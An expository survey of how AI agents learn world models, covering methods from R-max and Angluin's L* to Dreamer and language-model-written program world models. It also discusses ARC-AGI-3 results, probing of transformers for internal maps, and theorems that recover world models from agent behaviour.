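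P(|estimate − true probability| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05. With 100 trials, this gives an ε of about 0.14, so the true probability is probably between 0.56 and 0.84. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes about 18,400 trials, because halving the error requires four times as many trials. The bound holds for any true probability, but if the probability is near 0.7, fewer than half as many trials would be enough.

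Learning a whole environment takes far more tries. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, each of which either works or fails, the robot must estimate 400 probabilities. For all 400 estimates to be within 0.01 of the true values, with the same confidence, it needs about 48,000 tries of each action on each square, or 19 million in total. Even after 48,000 presses, it probably couldn't distinguish a button that does nothing from one that opens a trapdoor once in a million presses.

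### Optimism about the unknown

An agent learns nothing about actions that it never tries, so it needs a way to decide which ones to try. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, have the agent assume the best about everything it doesn't know:

1. Mark every action in every state as unknown. In the model, an unknown action leads to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward for ever.
2. Calculate the best plan for the next T steps in this model, and follow it.
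3. Once the agent has tried an action often enough in a state, mark it as known and replace the imaginary outcome with the observed reward and frequencies.
4. Calculate a new plan and repeat.

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 3 per step, a lever is still unknown, and the maximum reward is 10. The agent pulls the lever because its model assigns it a reward of 10. If the actual reward is 1, the agent goes back to the machine. Every plan therefore either earns nearly as much as possible or has a good chance of leading to an unknown action, and the agent eventually runs out of unknown actions.

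The guarantee covers policies whose average reward comes within ε of its long-run value in T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of that of the best such policy, after a number of steps that grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The number of steps can still be very large. For 10 states, T = 10, a maximum reward of 1 and an ε of 0.1, the paper's formula for "often enough" gives 64 billion tries of each action in each state. Users of the algorithm have to pick a much smaller number by hand.

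Later work tightened the bounds. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists a bound for R-max that grows with the square of the number of states, and one for a variant, MoRMax, that grows linearly. If an action always has the same effect in a given state, the agent needs to try it there only once. For that case, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a bound of states × actions × steps per run, which is 20,000 steps for the grid if a run lasts 50 steps.

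R-max also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and its guarantee doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz judge a policy by its value from the worst starting state, and say that their results are mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other. In the room with two buttons, an R-max agent that has tried neither button often enough may keep pressing until it falls through the trapdoor. It would still meet the guarantee, because its earnings are compared with what an agent can earn starting from the room below.

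### Caution about the unknown

Roni Stern and Brendan Juba took the opposite approach in 2017. Their agent uses records of plans that worked, rather than experiments, to learn when each action is certain to be applicable. It assumes that actions have fixed effects and that the records show every fact.

The method begins by treating everything that was true or false before an action as a precondition, then removes whatever later records rule out. Here are three successful uses of the `load` action from the delivery domain, with two irrelevant facts added:

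| Use | Van at shop | Box at shop | Box in van | Daylight | Radio | Preconditions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | off | all five |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | on | all except the radio |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | on | van at shop, box at shop, box not in van |

Each time the agent loads the box, the box ends up in the van and no longer at the shop, so the agent records both changes as effects. After the first loading, it can't tell whether loading also switches the radio off, because the radio was already off. This is harmless, since the model allows loading only when the radio is off, so the predicted result is the same either way. The leftover condition "box not in van" is also harmless, because a box at the shop is never in the van.

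The learned preconditions include all the real ones, so any plan a planner finds with this model will work in the real environment. But the planner may find no plan when one exists. For example, after two uses, the agent still wouldn't load a box at night. Stern and Juba showed that this risk shrinks as the agent sees more plans, provided new problems resemble the old ones.

Ruling out conditions takes much less data than estimating probabilities. If each of 100 irrelevant facts is true half the time, independently of the others, an average of only 0.2 of them remain on the list of possible conditions after ten uses of an action. But a fact that never varies in the records stays on the list no matter how many records there are, so a thousand daytime deliveries wouldn't teach the agent that it can load in the dark.

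### Finding hidden states by asking questions

Neither approach works if the agent can't read the whole state. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns the rules of a device whose internal states are invisible. The learner can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether the device accepts a particular sequence of inputs. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton and receives either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a sequence that only one of the two accepts.

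Take a door that opens, and stays open, once somebody has presented a card and then entered a PIN. The agent can reset the door, try any sequence of cards and PINs, and see whether it opens. L* proceeds as follows:

1. The door is shut at the start, after a card and after a PIN. With nothing to distinguish these histories, the agent proposes an automaton with one state, in which the door never opens.
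2. The counterexample is "card, PIN", which opens the door.
3. The empty history and "card" looked the same, but a PIN opens the door after one and not after the other. The agent therefore adds a test to its table: would the door be open after one more PIN?
4. With this test, the histories fall into three groups, which become the states of the next automaton. The equivalence query confirms it.

| History | Open now | Open after one more PIN | State |
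|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no card |
| card | no | yes | card accepted |
| card, PIN | yes | yes | open |

The whole process takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. In general, the agent extends its table until two conditions hold (Smofsky and Panangaden, 2024, *Learning Automata*). First, every history that is one input longer than a listed history must match a listed history. Second, histories that match must still match after the same further input. A hidden state is then just a prediction of how the device will respond to every test in the table.

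Each new automaton has more states than the last, so a device with n states needs at most n equivalence queries. Angluin also proved that neither kind of query alone is enough to learn every automaton in polynomial time.

Nobody can answer equivalence queries about a real device whose workings are unknown, so engineers usually run many test sequences instead. The learned automaton is then only as reliable as the tests. The method also requires resetting the device, and a single wrong answer can corrupt the table. These conditions suit software and electronics. L* has produced models of Windows 8's implementation of TCP, a protocol for network connections, and of a Visa debit card (Topos Institute, 2022).

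### Training in imagined trajectories

A camera image has too many possible values for tables or queries. Neural world models compress it instead. The best-known family is Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, whose third version, DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It works in a cycle:

1. One network compresses each image into a short code.
2. A second network keeps a memory of the run. From this memory and the latest action, it predicts the next code before seeing the next image.
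3. Further networks reconstruct the image from the code and memory, and predict the reward and whether the run will end.
4. All of them learn from recorded runs, by reducing the differences between what they predicted and what happened.
5. The agent's policy then trains on imagined trajectories. Each one starts from a recorded moment and continues for 15 steps in the space of codes, without drawing any images.
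6. The improved policy acts in the real environment and adds new runs to the records.

The second network predicts a probability for each possible code, so it can represent chance events, and its memory can carry information that the current image doesn't show. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Collecting them takes a long series of steps, including making a wooden pickaxe and then a stone one.

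Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without practicing in the game itself. It learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of video, then trained its policy inside that model. In hour-long tests, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of runs but found a diamond in only 0.7 percent, so the approach can work on a task of this length, but not reliably.

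Dreamer keeps its imagined trajectories short partly because prediction errors accumulate. If each predicted step is exactly right 99 percent of the time, all 20 steps of a trajectory are right 82 percent of the time, and all 100 steps of a longer one only 37 percent. Small errors may not matter when an agent is steering a car, but they do when it has to count its remaining keys.

### Programs as world models

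A program can represent a transition rule exactly, and language models have made such programs easy to write. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model write the rules in Python and revise them whenever they conflict with what the agent observes. Like R-max, WorldCoder is optimistic, in that it looks for a program that fits the data and under which the agent can reach a reward. The agent then acts on that program and learns from the result.

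More recent systems use much the same loop. Suppose an agent doesn't know the rules of the earlier driving task but can read all the variables every tenth of a second. It records a run at full power (10) with a mass of 2.

1. *Propose.* The language model writes a program with the four update rules.
2. *Replay.* The system runs the program on every recorded transition. The first ten match. On the eleventh, the program predicts a velocity of 3.32 and an energy of −1, but the record shows 3.16 and 0.
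3. *Repair.* The model adds the missing rule, that an empty tank gives no power, and the system replays the whole record again.
4. *Plan.* A search program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal according to the new rules.
5. *Act.* The agent carries out the plan one step at a time, and stops at the first result that differs from the prediction.

The repaired program is:

```
def step(s, power, dt=0.1):
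    if s["energy"] <= 0:      # added after the mismatch
        power = 0
    return {"time":     s["time"] + dt,
            "energy":   s["energy"] - dt * power,
            "position": s["position"] + dt * s["v2"] ** 0.5,
            "v2":       s["v2"] + 2 * dt * power / s["mass"],
            "mass":     s["mass"]}
```

(The entry `v2` is the square of the velocity.) The program now reproduces the record, but so would one that cuts the engine after one second regardless of how much fuel is left. The program also lets the fuel level fall below zero. At a power of 3, the tank holds 0.1 units after 33 steps, and the program burns another 0.3, leaving −0.2. Only a run at a different power would reveal either problem.

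*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a workspace for such programs, along with tools for replay, search and step-by-step checking. The model decides when to experiment and what to revise. Zeng, Wang and colleagues tested this setup on three sets of games whose rules the player has to discover, and compared it with simpler setups that used the same language models. The ARC-AGI-3 score in the table reflects how many levels a player completes and how few actions it needs, relative to people playing for the first time.

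| Test | Language model | Without Schema | With Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, score | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, score | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, score | Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| DiG-bench, games won out of 21 | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 11 | 19 |
| DiG-bench, games won out of 21 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 19 | 21 |
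| MazeBench, gems after 20,673 actions | GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 30 |

On DiG-bench, Schema helped less when the model was allowed to reason for longer. Schema also led the model to act more cautiously, and at medium reasoning effort the number of lives lost fell from 96 to 34.

Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, using Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest ARC-AGI-3 games. The full system scored 72.9 percent. It scored 62.3 without the replay check, 59.2 without the search tools, and 58.8 with notes in prose instead of a program. Removing the check after each action caused the largest drop, to 52.4. In one game, the agent without this check assumed it could reuse refuelling stations that work only once. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

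A program also stays compact as the agent learns. After about 20,000 actions in MazeBench, a maze of 256 rooms, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while the notes in the version that kept them in prose had 6,133. Early on, the program gained the rule that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way. About 25,000 actions later, the agent used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a new room, and every step went as predicted.

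*MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a rulebook in ordinary language, and the language model writes the code from it. The system accepts new code only if replay reproduces every cell of every recorded screen and the model judges that the code follows the rulebook. With Claude Opus 5, it completed all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in 7,518 actions, or 44 percent of the human total. The rulebook seems to help only modestly. In three games, the system needed 617 actions with it and 677 without, and completed every level either way.

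Zhao and colleagues focus more on the problem that several programs can fit the same record. If every wall so far has been in column 7, the rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" make the same predictions. An agent that follows one of these models may never visit a place where that model fails. They therefore tried keeping two models, choosing one to plan with and checking both against the result. In the game with the highest human action count, this reduced the total from 899 actions to 597. This is a single comparison, so part of the difference may be luck.

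They also applied the method to the Atari game Pong, where the agent has to react continuously. After 9,504 frames of experience, the finished program won 21–0 in each of three test games. EfficientZero, a neural method that also learns a world model, used 400,000 frames to reach an average winning margin of 20.1. This comparison leaves out what the language model had already learned from its training text about bouncing balls, and very probably about Pong, whereas EfficientZero started with no prior knowledge.

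### Noise, hidden variables and images

The methods need different amounts of data and fail in different conditions:

| Method | Data needed | Chance events | Hidden variables | Situations outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with R-max | many tries of every action in every state | estimates their probabilities | not allowed | assumes the maximum reward |
| Safe action models | few successful plans, if irrelevant facts vary | not allowed | not allowed | refuses to act |
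| L* | polynomially many questions, with resets | not allowed | finds them as states of the automaton | exact if the final automaton is right |
| Dreamer | thousands to millions of steps, or long recordings | predicts probabilities | learns a memory | unreliable |
| Programs with exact replay | tens to thousands of actions, plus a trained language model | not allowed | rebuilds them by replaying the run | applies the learned rule, right or wrong |

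A single chance event can make every deterministic program fail an exact replay. PoE-World, which Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles chance by combining many small programs that each give probabilities for one aspect of the world. The system multiplies their predictions, giving more weight to programs that have predicted well. If two equally weighted programs each give an 80 percent chance that a ball will move right instead of left, together they give 94 percent. Because each program covers only one aspect of the world, the rules for different objects can change separately.

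In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for a simulated queue with a 30 percent chance of an arrival at each step. Two thirds of the programs passed the checks, and their arrival rates were within 1.2 percentage points of 30 percent. But the model's instructions had included that rate. To learn it as precisely from observation, the model would have had to count arrivals over about 12,800 transitions, according to Hoeffding's bound.

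Programs can track a hidden variable if the agent knows its starting value, as with the fuel in the driving task. Whenever Memento 3 revises its code, it recalculates such variables by replaying the run from the beginning under the new rules.

Rules are harder to learn from images. ARC-AGI-3 shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, which a program can read exactly, but a photograph doesn't divide into objects so easily. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) write the complete transition rules in temporal logic and train a neural network only to recognise what is in the picture. The network learns from a few yes-or-no labels for each run, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. In *Code World Model*, Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) argue that more video alone won't solve the problem, because video shows outcomes and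 not the rules behind them, and some important changes happen off screen. In their prototype, code keeps track of the world and a video model draws it.

### Outside the range of the data

Schwoebel and colleagues also compared programs with statistical learners on the same observations. Their test world is a simulated software project with a backlog, a number of bugs, and "debt", which builds up when the team ships work in a hurry. At certain steps, the number of bugs rises by the debt divided by 4, rounded down.

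Three learners each received 1,000 transitions produced by random actions. One was a language model with 7 billion parameters, which had to write a program from the transitions without being told the rules. The others were a small neural network and a method that looks up the most similar recorded case. All three then made predictions for cases within the usual range and for cases with numbers ten times as large. A prediction counted as correct only if every variable was right.

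| Method | What it received | Correct, usual range | Correct, ten times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | the rules in words | 100% | 100% |
| Program | 1,000 transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | 1,000 transitions | 40% | 0% |
| Most similar case | 1,000 transitions | 17% | 0% |

Within the usual range, the program was hardly better than the neural network. Its advantage is that a rule such as "add 1 to the debt" works equally well for 4 and 40. The lookup method was bound to fail at the larger scale because it can only repeat results close to those it has seen. These learners are much simpler than Dreamer, so the zeros don't show how a large neural world model would perform.

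Errors outside the range matter because planning takes an agent into unfamiliar states. In a related comparison with 10,000 transitions, a planner using the exact program scored 7.5, while one using a neural network scored −2.6. In these tests, planning with a learned model was often worse than acting without one.

The written rules raised this language model's score from 43 to 100 percent. From the transitions alone, a larger model with 30 billion parameters scored 33 percent, and a third model scored 43. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the low scores come from the data. If the debt never reaches 4, it never causes a bug, and the record fits dividing by 4, by 5 or by 10 equally well. Three small models are weak evidence about a much stronger one, which might guess the right rule from knowledge of similar systems, though the record still couldn't confirm the guess.

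Such guesses can also mislead. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a survival game with variants in which cows attack the player and stones yield diamonds, so an agent that relies on the names of things will be wrong. The system stores rules about roles, such as "a source of some material", rather than about cows or stones. When a prediction fails, the system first tries changing a detail, such as which material a stone yields. It gives the object a different role only if that isn't enough.

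An agent can learn more from well-chosen actions than from random ones. In another test, Schwoebel and colleagues gave a learner a list of 108 candidate rules for the project and hid which one was true. A learner that watched random actions took 14.7 transitions on average to find the rule, but it failed to find two of the five hidden rules within its budget because the debt rarely grew large enough to distinguish them from other candidates. A learner that chose the actions on which the remaining candidates disagreed most, and broke ties by building up debt, found all five in 11.2 transitions on average.

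## How can one tell whether the learned rules are right?

One can test a learned model by comparing its predictions with what happens next, but a model that scores well on single steps can still fail often over long sequences. As the previous section showed, if a model's errors are independent and it is right 99 percent of the time at each step, it gets all of 100 steps right only 37 percent of the time.

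Planning makes the problem worse because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan may have the best predicted result only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose a model of the driving task lacks the rule that an empty tank gives no power. Runs at a constant power below 2 never empty the tank within 5 seconds, so the model predicts every step correctly. A planner searching for the fastest run will choose full power all the way and predict arrival after 2.43 seconds instead of the actual 2.86.

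Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 10, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5, so the plan the planner chooses will nearly always be worth less than estimated.

A program can get a near-perfect one-step score without learning anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states. Its failure to track the board shows up only in sequences of moves long enough to fill a column. The L* algorithm relies on the same principle, that two states differ if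 some sequence of inputs, however long, works in one and fails in the other.

### Directions from a taxi model

Vafa and colleagues applied this principle to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They trained three networks on turn-by-turn directions for rides through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but never gave them a map. The first learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes calculated with slightly altered distances, and the third from random routes. Between 96 and 99 percent of the routes they produced for new trips were valid, and the first network found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

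The researchers then took pairs of different routes that ended at the same intersection, with the same destination. Whatever can legally follow one route can also follow the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. They also took pairs of routes that led to different places. Some continuations are legal after only one route in such a pair, and the researchers measured how many of these the network could identify. Finally, they forced random detours on the taxi.

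| Training rides | Next turn legal | Same continuations from the same place | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid rides, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Altered distances | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Even for the third network, only 74 percent of rides were valid when the chance of a detour was 75 percent. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

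That conclusion turned out to be wrong for the third network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's internal activity and found a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection. They could read the taxi's position from these patterns with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections. To check that the network uses the patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with that of another intersection. For 94 percent of the intersections tested, the network then usually gave the correct turn for the new position. The patterns also contained information about the streets. Given an intersection's pattern and a turn, a simple decoder identified the next intersection 89 percent of the time.

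So the network has learned the street map well but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a few hundred dimensions. The signal for the current position weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination, which is very rare in training. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become stronger than the correct one. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the score for accepting the same continuations from the same place rose from 52 to 69 percent.

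The original diagnosis is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13 and 17 percent of the intersections with the same accuracy.

A failure in behaviour doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong transition rules or the right rules and a wrong estimate of the current state. These problems need different fixes. Training on more varied taxi rides helps an agent learn the map, but an agent that loses its place needs a better way to track its position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers, which helps transformers keep track of a state, substantially improved results on the taxi task, while making layers wider made almost no difference.

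### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well because it has learned a rule that works only in familiar conditions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving a trained network a new task and very little data. If the network has learned the variables that govern its environment, its generalizations should depend on them.

Researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems outside its training data. They then gave it a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the force elsewhere. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The transformer's predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas found that they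 fit a nonsensical law, which differed between samples of the data.

One can predict an orbit accurately without knowing the force law. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its path. The two descriptions agree as long as nothing disturbs the orbit. If a spacecraft fires its engine, however, the force law gives the new orbit from the craft's position and velocity, while one ellipse fitted to all its past positions will be wrong. An agent's actions disturb its environment in a similar way, so an agent that plans needs rules like the force law, which still hold after it acts.

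Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and found part of it in the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't calculate distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on them. They made three changes:

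- The network received coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- They added noise to its training inputs, so that small errors wouldn't build up when it predicted many steps ahead.
- They limited its input to the most recent positions.

With the first two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses. It developed internal representations of the force only with the third. Applying Newton's law requires only the current position and velocity, which one can estimate from two successive positions, whereas fitting an ellipse requires a longer record.

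The third change works because the researchers knew that older positions don't matter here. They do matter in other environments, such as the driving task, where a short window would keep the agent from tracking its fuel.

### Games without instructions

The tests so far require someone who already knows the true rules, and the networks learned from data that others had collected. An agent that has to discover the rules itself must also decide what to try. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) therefore proposes *WorldTest*, a procedure in which the agent explores an environment freely and then faces scored tasks that test what it has learned. In AutumnBench, a set of environments built for this procedure, people did better than five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five are now far behind the best models, so the result is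 weak evidence about current ones.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games from the previous section, tests exploration and planning together. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player can use a few keys, click on a cell of the coloured grid and sometimes undo a move. The player is not told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it.

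The score counts actions but not thinking. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

min(1.15, h / a)².

The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, which heavily penalizes blind search. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that uses 20 scores 25 percent, and one that uses 50 scores 4 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 percent.

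In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5 percent. If every game had five levels, a model would get about that score by matching people on the first level of 4 out of 55 games and completing nothing else. The table's scores from after March come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
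| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

These are results on private games. The much higher scores for GPT-5.6 in the previous section come from the public games, which are easier.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent when the system also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 96.7 percent with these additions, compared with 35.2 percent without them. Most of the points lost in the standard set-up therefore seem to come from information the model no longer had. With its reasoning kept and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions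 than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra developed an algebra-like shorthand for its notes. The entry `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a set order. Another, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, records the time and the player's position, load and direction. Other notes contain the rules of the game. Together, the notes form a small formal description of the task. When Astra could also run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened.

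An agent can win a game without getting all its rules right. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played the public games, and compared 144 successful runs with published records of language models. In their successful runs, the models accepted a false rule 593 times and later corrected it in 451 cases, leaving 142 with no correction on record. In the human recordings, people later corrected 11 of 15 false rules. People don't say everything they think, so the smaller number doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, though the researchers checked samples by hand and found few errors.

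A perfect score also leaves much untested. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Nothing changes until the player acts, so an agent never has to keep up with events. It never has to estimate a probability either, because the games have nothing like the button that opens a trapdoor once in 10,000 presses. Liu, Warrier and colleagues recommend new tests whose rules contradict familiar expectations and become clear only after many observations.

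### Reading the rules from an agent's choices

Instead of testing an agent's predictions, an observer can infer them from its choices. Richens and colleagues proved that this works for any agent that is good enough at long tasks, however its developers built or trained it. Their theorem measures the length of a task by its depth n, the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The observer can then calculate an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p such that

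|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is √(0.5 / 90), so the error is at most 0.075. A less reliable agent gives the same bound if it can handle longer goals, which need a depth of 901 when δ = 0.9.

The proof uses either-or goals. Take the robot from the previous section that succeeds in climbing a ramp 70 percent of the time, and suppose it has learned this from experience. The observer gives it the following goal for some number k:

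- *either* turn left first, then try the ramp 50 times and succeed at most k times;
- *or* turn right first, then try the ramp 50 times and succeed more than k times.

The robot can't influence the outcome of an attempt, so it can only choose the likelier alternative. Its first turn reveals the choice, so the observer doesn't need to watch any climbs. If k is 34, "more than 34" has a probability of 57 percent, and a perfect agent turns right. If k is 35, "at most 35" has a probability of 55 percent, and it turns left. The observer raises k from 0 until the robot switches, at 35, and estimates the probability as 35/50, or 0.7. Each attempt adds two subgoals (reaching the ramp and getting the required outcome) and the first turn adds one, so 50 attempts give a depth of 101.

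The bound includes δ because an imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. In this example, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must still switch at the same point as a perfect agent, because choosing the less likely alternative at k = 34 or k = 35 would give it less than 90 percent of the best possible chance. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller.

For rare events, the guarantee is weak. If an action has an unusual outcome once in 10,000 tries, the formula allows an error of about 0.0015 at the same depth and failure rate, which is 15 times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating the event as impossible. For outcomes that are certain or impossible, by contrast, the bound is zero. In a city where every turn always leads to the same intersection, an agent that meets the conditions would reveal the exact map.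 The taxi networks trained on shortest routes succeeded only on familiar kinds of trip, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can read the whole state and choose between at least two actions. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other. This excludes moves with no way back, since the agent has to return to the same state for each attempt. Finally, the agent must choose its actions without randomizing.

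Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then asked them either-or questions with up to 50 attempts or repetitions. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's condition.

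However, these agents had explicit models, which they had learned from their training steps and used for planning. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, but it provides no evidence that an agent trained without a model would develop one. That claim rests on the proof, which doesn't show how often training produces agents that meet its conditions.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals needn't have a model. Suppose two buttons each turn on a lamp with the same unknown probability. An agent that wants the lamp on at the next step does equally well with either button, so its choice is the same whether the probability is 1 percent or 99 percent. Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that the transition probabilities can't be bounded from the behaviour of a perfect agent with only immediate goals.

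In this theorem, "contains a world model" means only that the agent's choices over many possible goals contain enough information to calculate the transition probabilities. The agent need not have a separate component that predicts the next state, or plan by consulting one. An observer usually can't extract the model from a single run, because the method needs the agent's responses to many different goals. The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly. An agent with a perfect map and a poor planner may fail the test, though an examination of its internal activity might find the map.

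Other results, such as Cifuentes's extension to random behaviour and partial observability, relax the assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical lobbies, but the lift is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A robot that reliably finds the lift in both must remember something from before it reached the lobby. Yamin and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal agent needs such memory whenever two environments require different actions in the same state and the agent is likely to pass through that state.

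The robot could satisfy this requirement by remembering a single word, "left" or "right", which reveals almost nothing about how the rest of the building works. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can approximately recover the local transition rules from the agent's memory only when the memory also contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional goals. These goals are chosen so that their values depend on what happens at the next step.

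## Can an agent be proved to meet its specification?

A proof that an agent meets its specification covers every run that a model of the environment allows, whereas an agent that passes every test can still fail in a case nobody tried. The proof requires the environment model, a formal specification, and a checker, which is a program that rejects any proof with an invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that the checker is a small, verified program, so even a language model that often makes things up can write the proof. The checker rejects the bad attempts and the language model tries again.

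The checker compares a proof only with the model and the specification, so a proof based on a model of dry roads, like a shield based on the same model, doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet its specification on icy roads.

### The chance of a crash

When the environment involves chance, probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an agent is to break its specification. Suppose a delivery robot is in one of three states: driving, skidding or crashed. Each minute, a driving robot has a 1 percent chance of starting to skid. A skidding robot has a 10 percent chance of crashing in the next minute, and otherwise returns to driving. A crashed robot stays crashed. The specification allows at most a 1 percent chance of a crash in an hour.

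The program works backwards from the end of the hour. Let D(n) be the chance of a crash within n minutes if the robot is driving now, and S(n) the chance if it is skidding. Both are 0 when no time is left, and for each extra minute

D(n + 1) = 0.99 × D(n) + 0.01 × S(n)

S(n + 1) = 0.9 × D(n) + 0.1.

| Minutes left | Crash chance if driving | Crash chance if skidding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
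| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.199% | 10.09% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 15.0% |

The robot therefore breaks its specification. If it drives more slowly and the chance of a skid falls to 0.1 percent a minute, the chance of a crash falls to 0.6 percent an hour, which meets the limit. A tester who watched 100 hours of slow driving would have a 55 percent chance of seeing no crash. But a robot with a 2 percent chance of a crash an hour, twice the limit, would have a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 hours without one.

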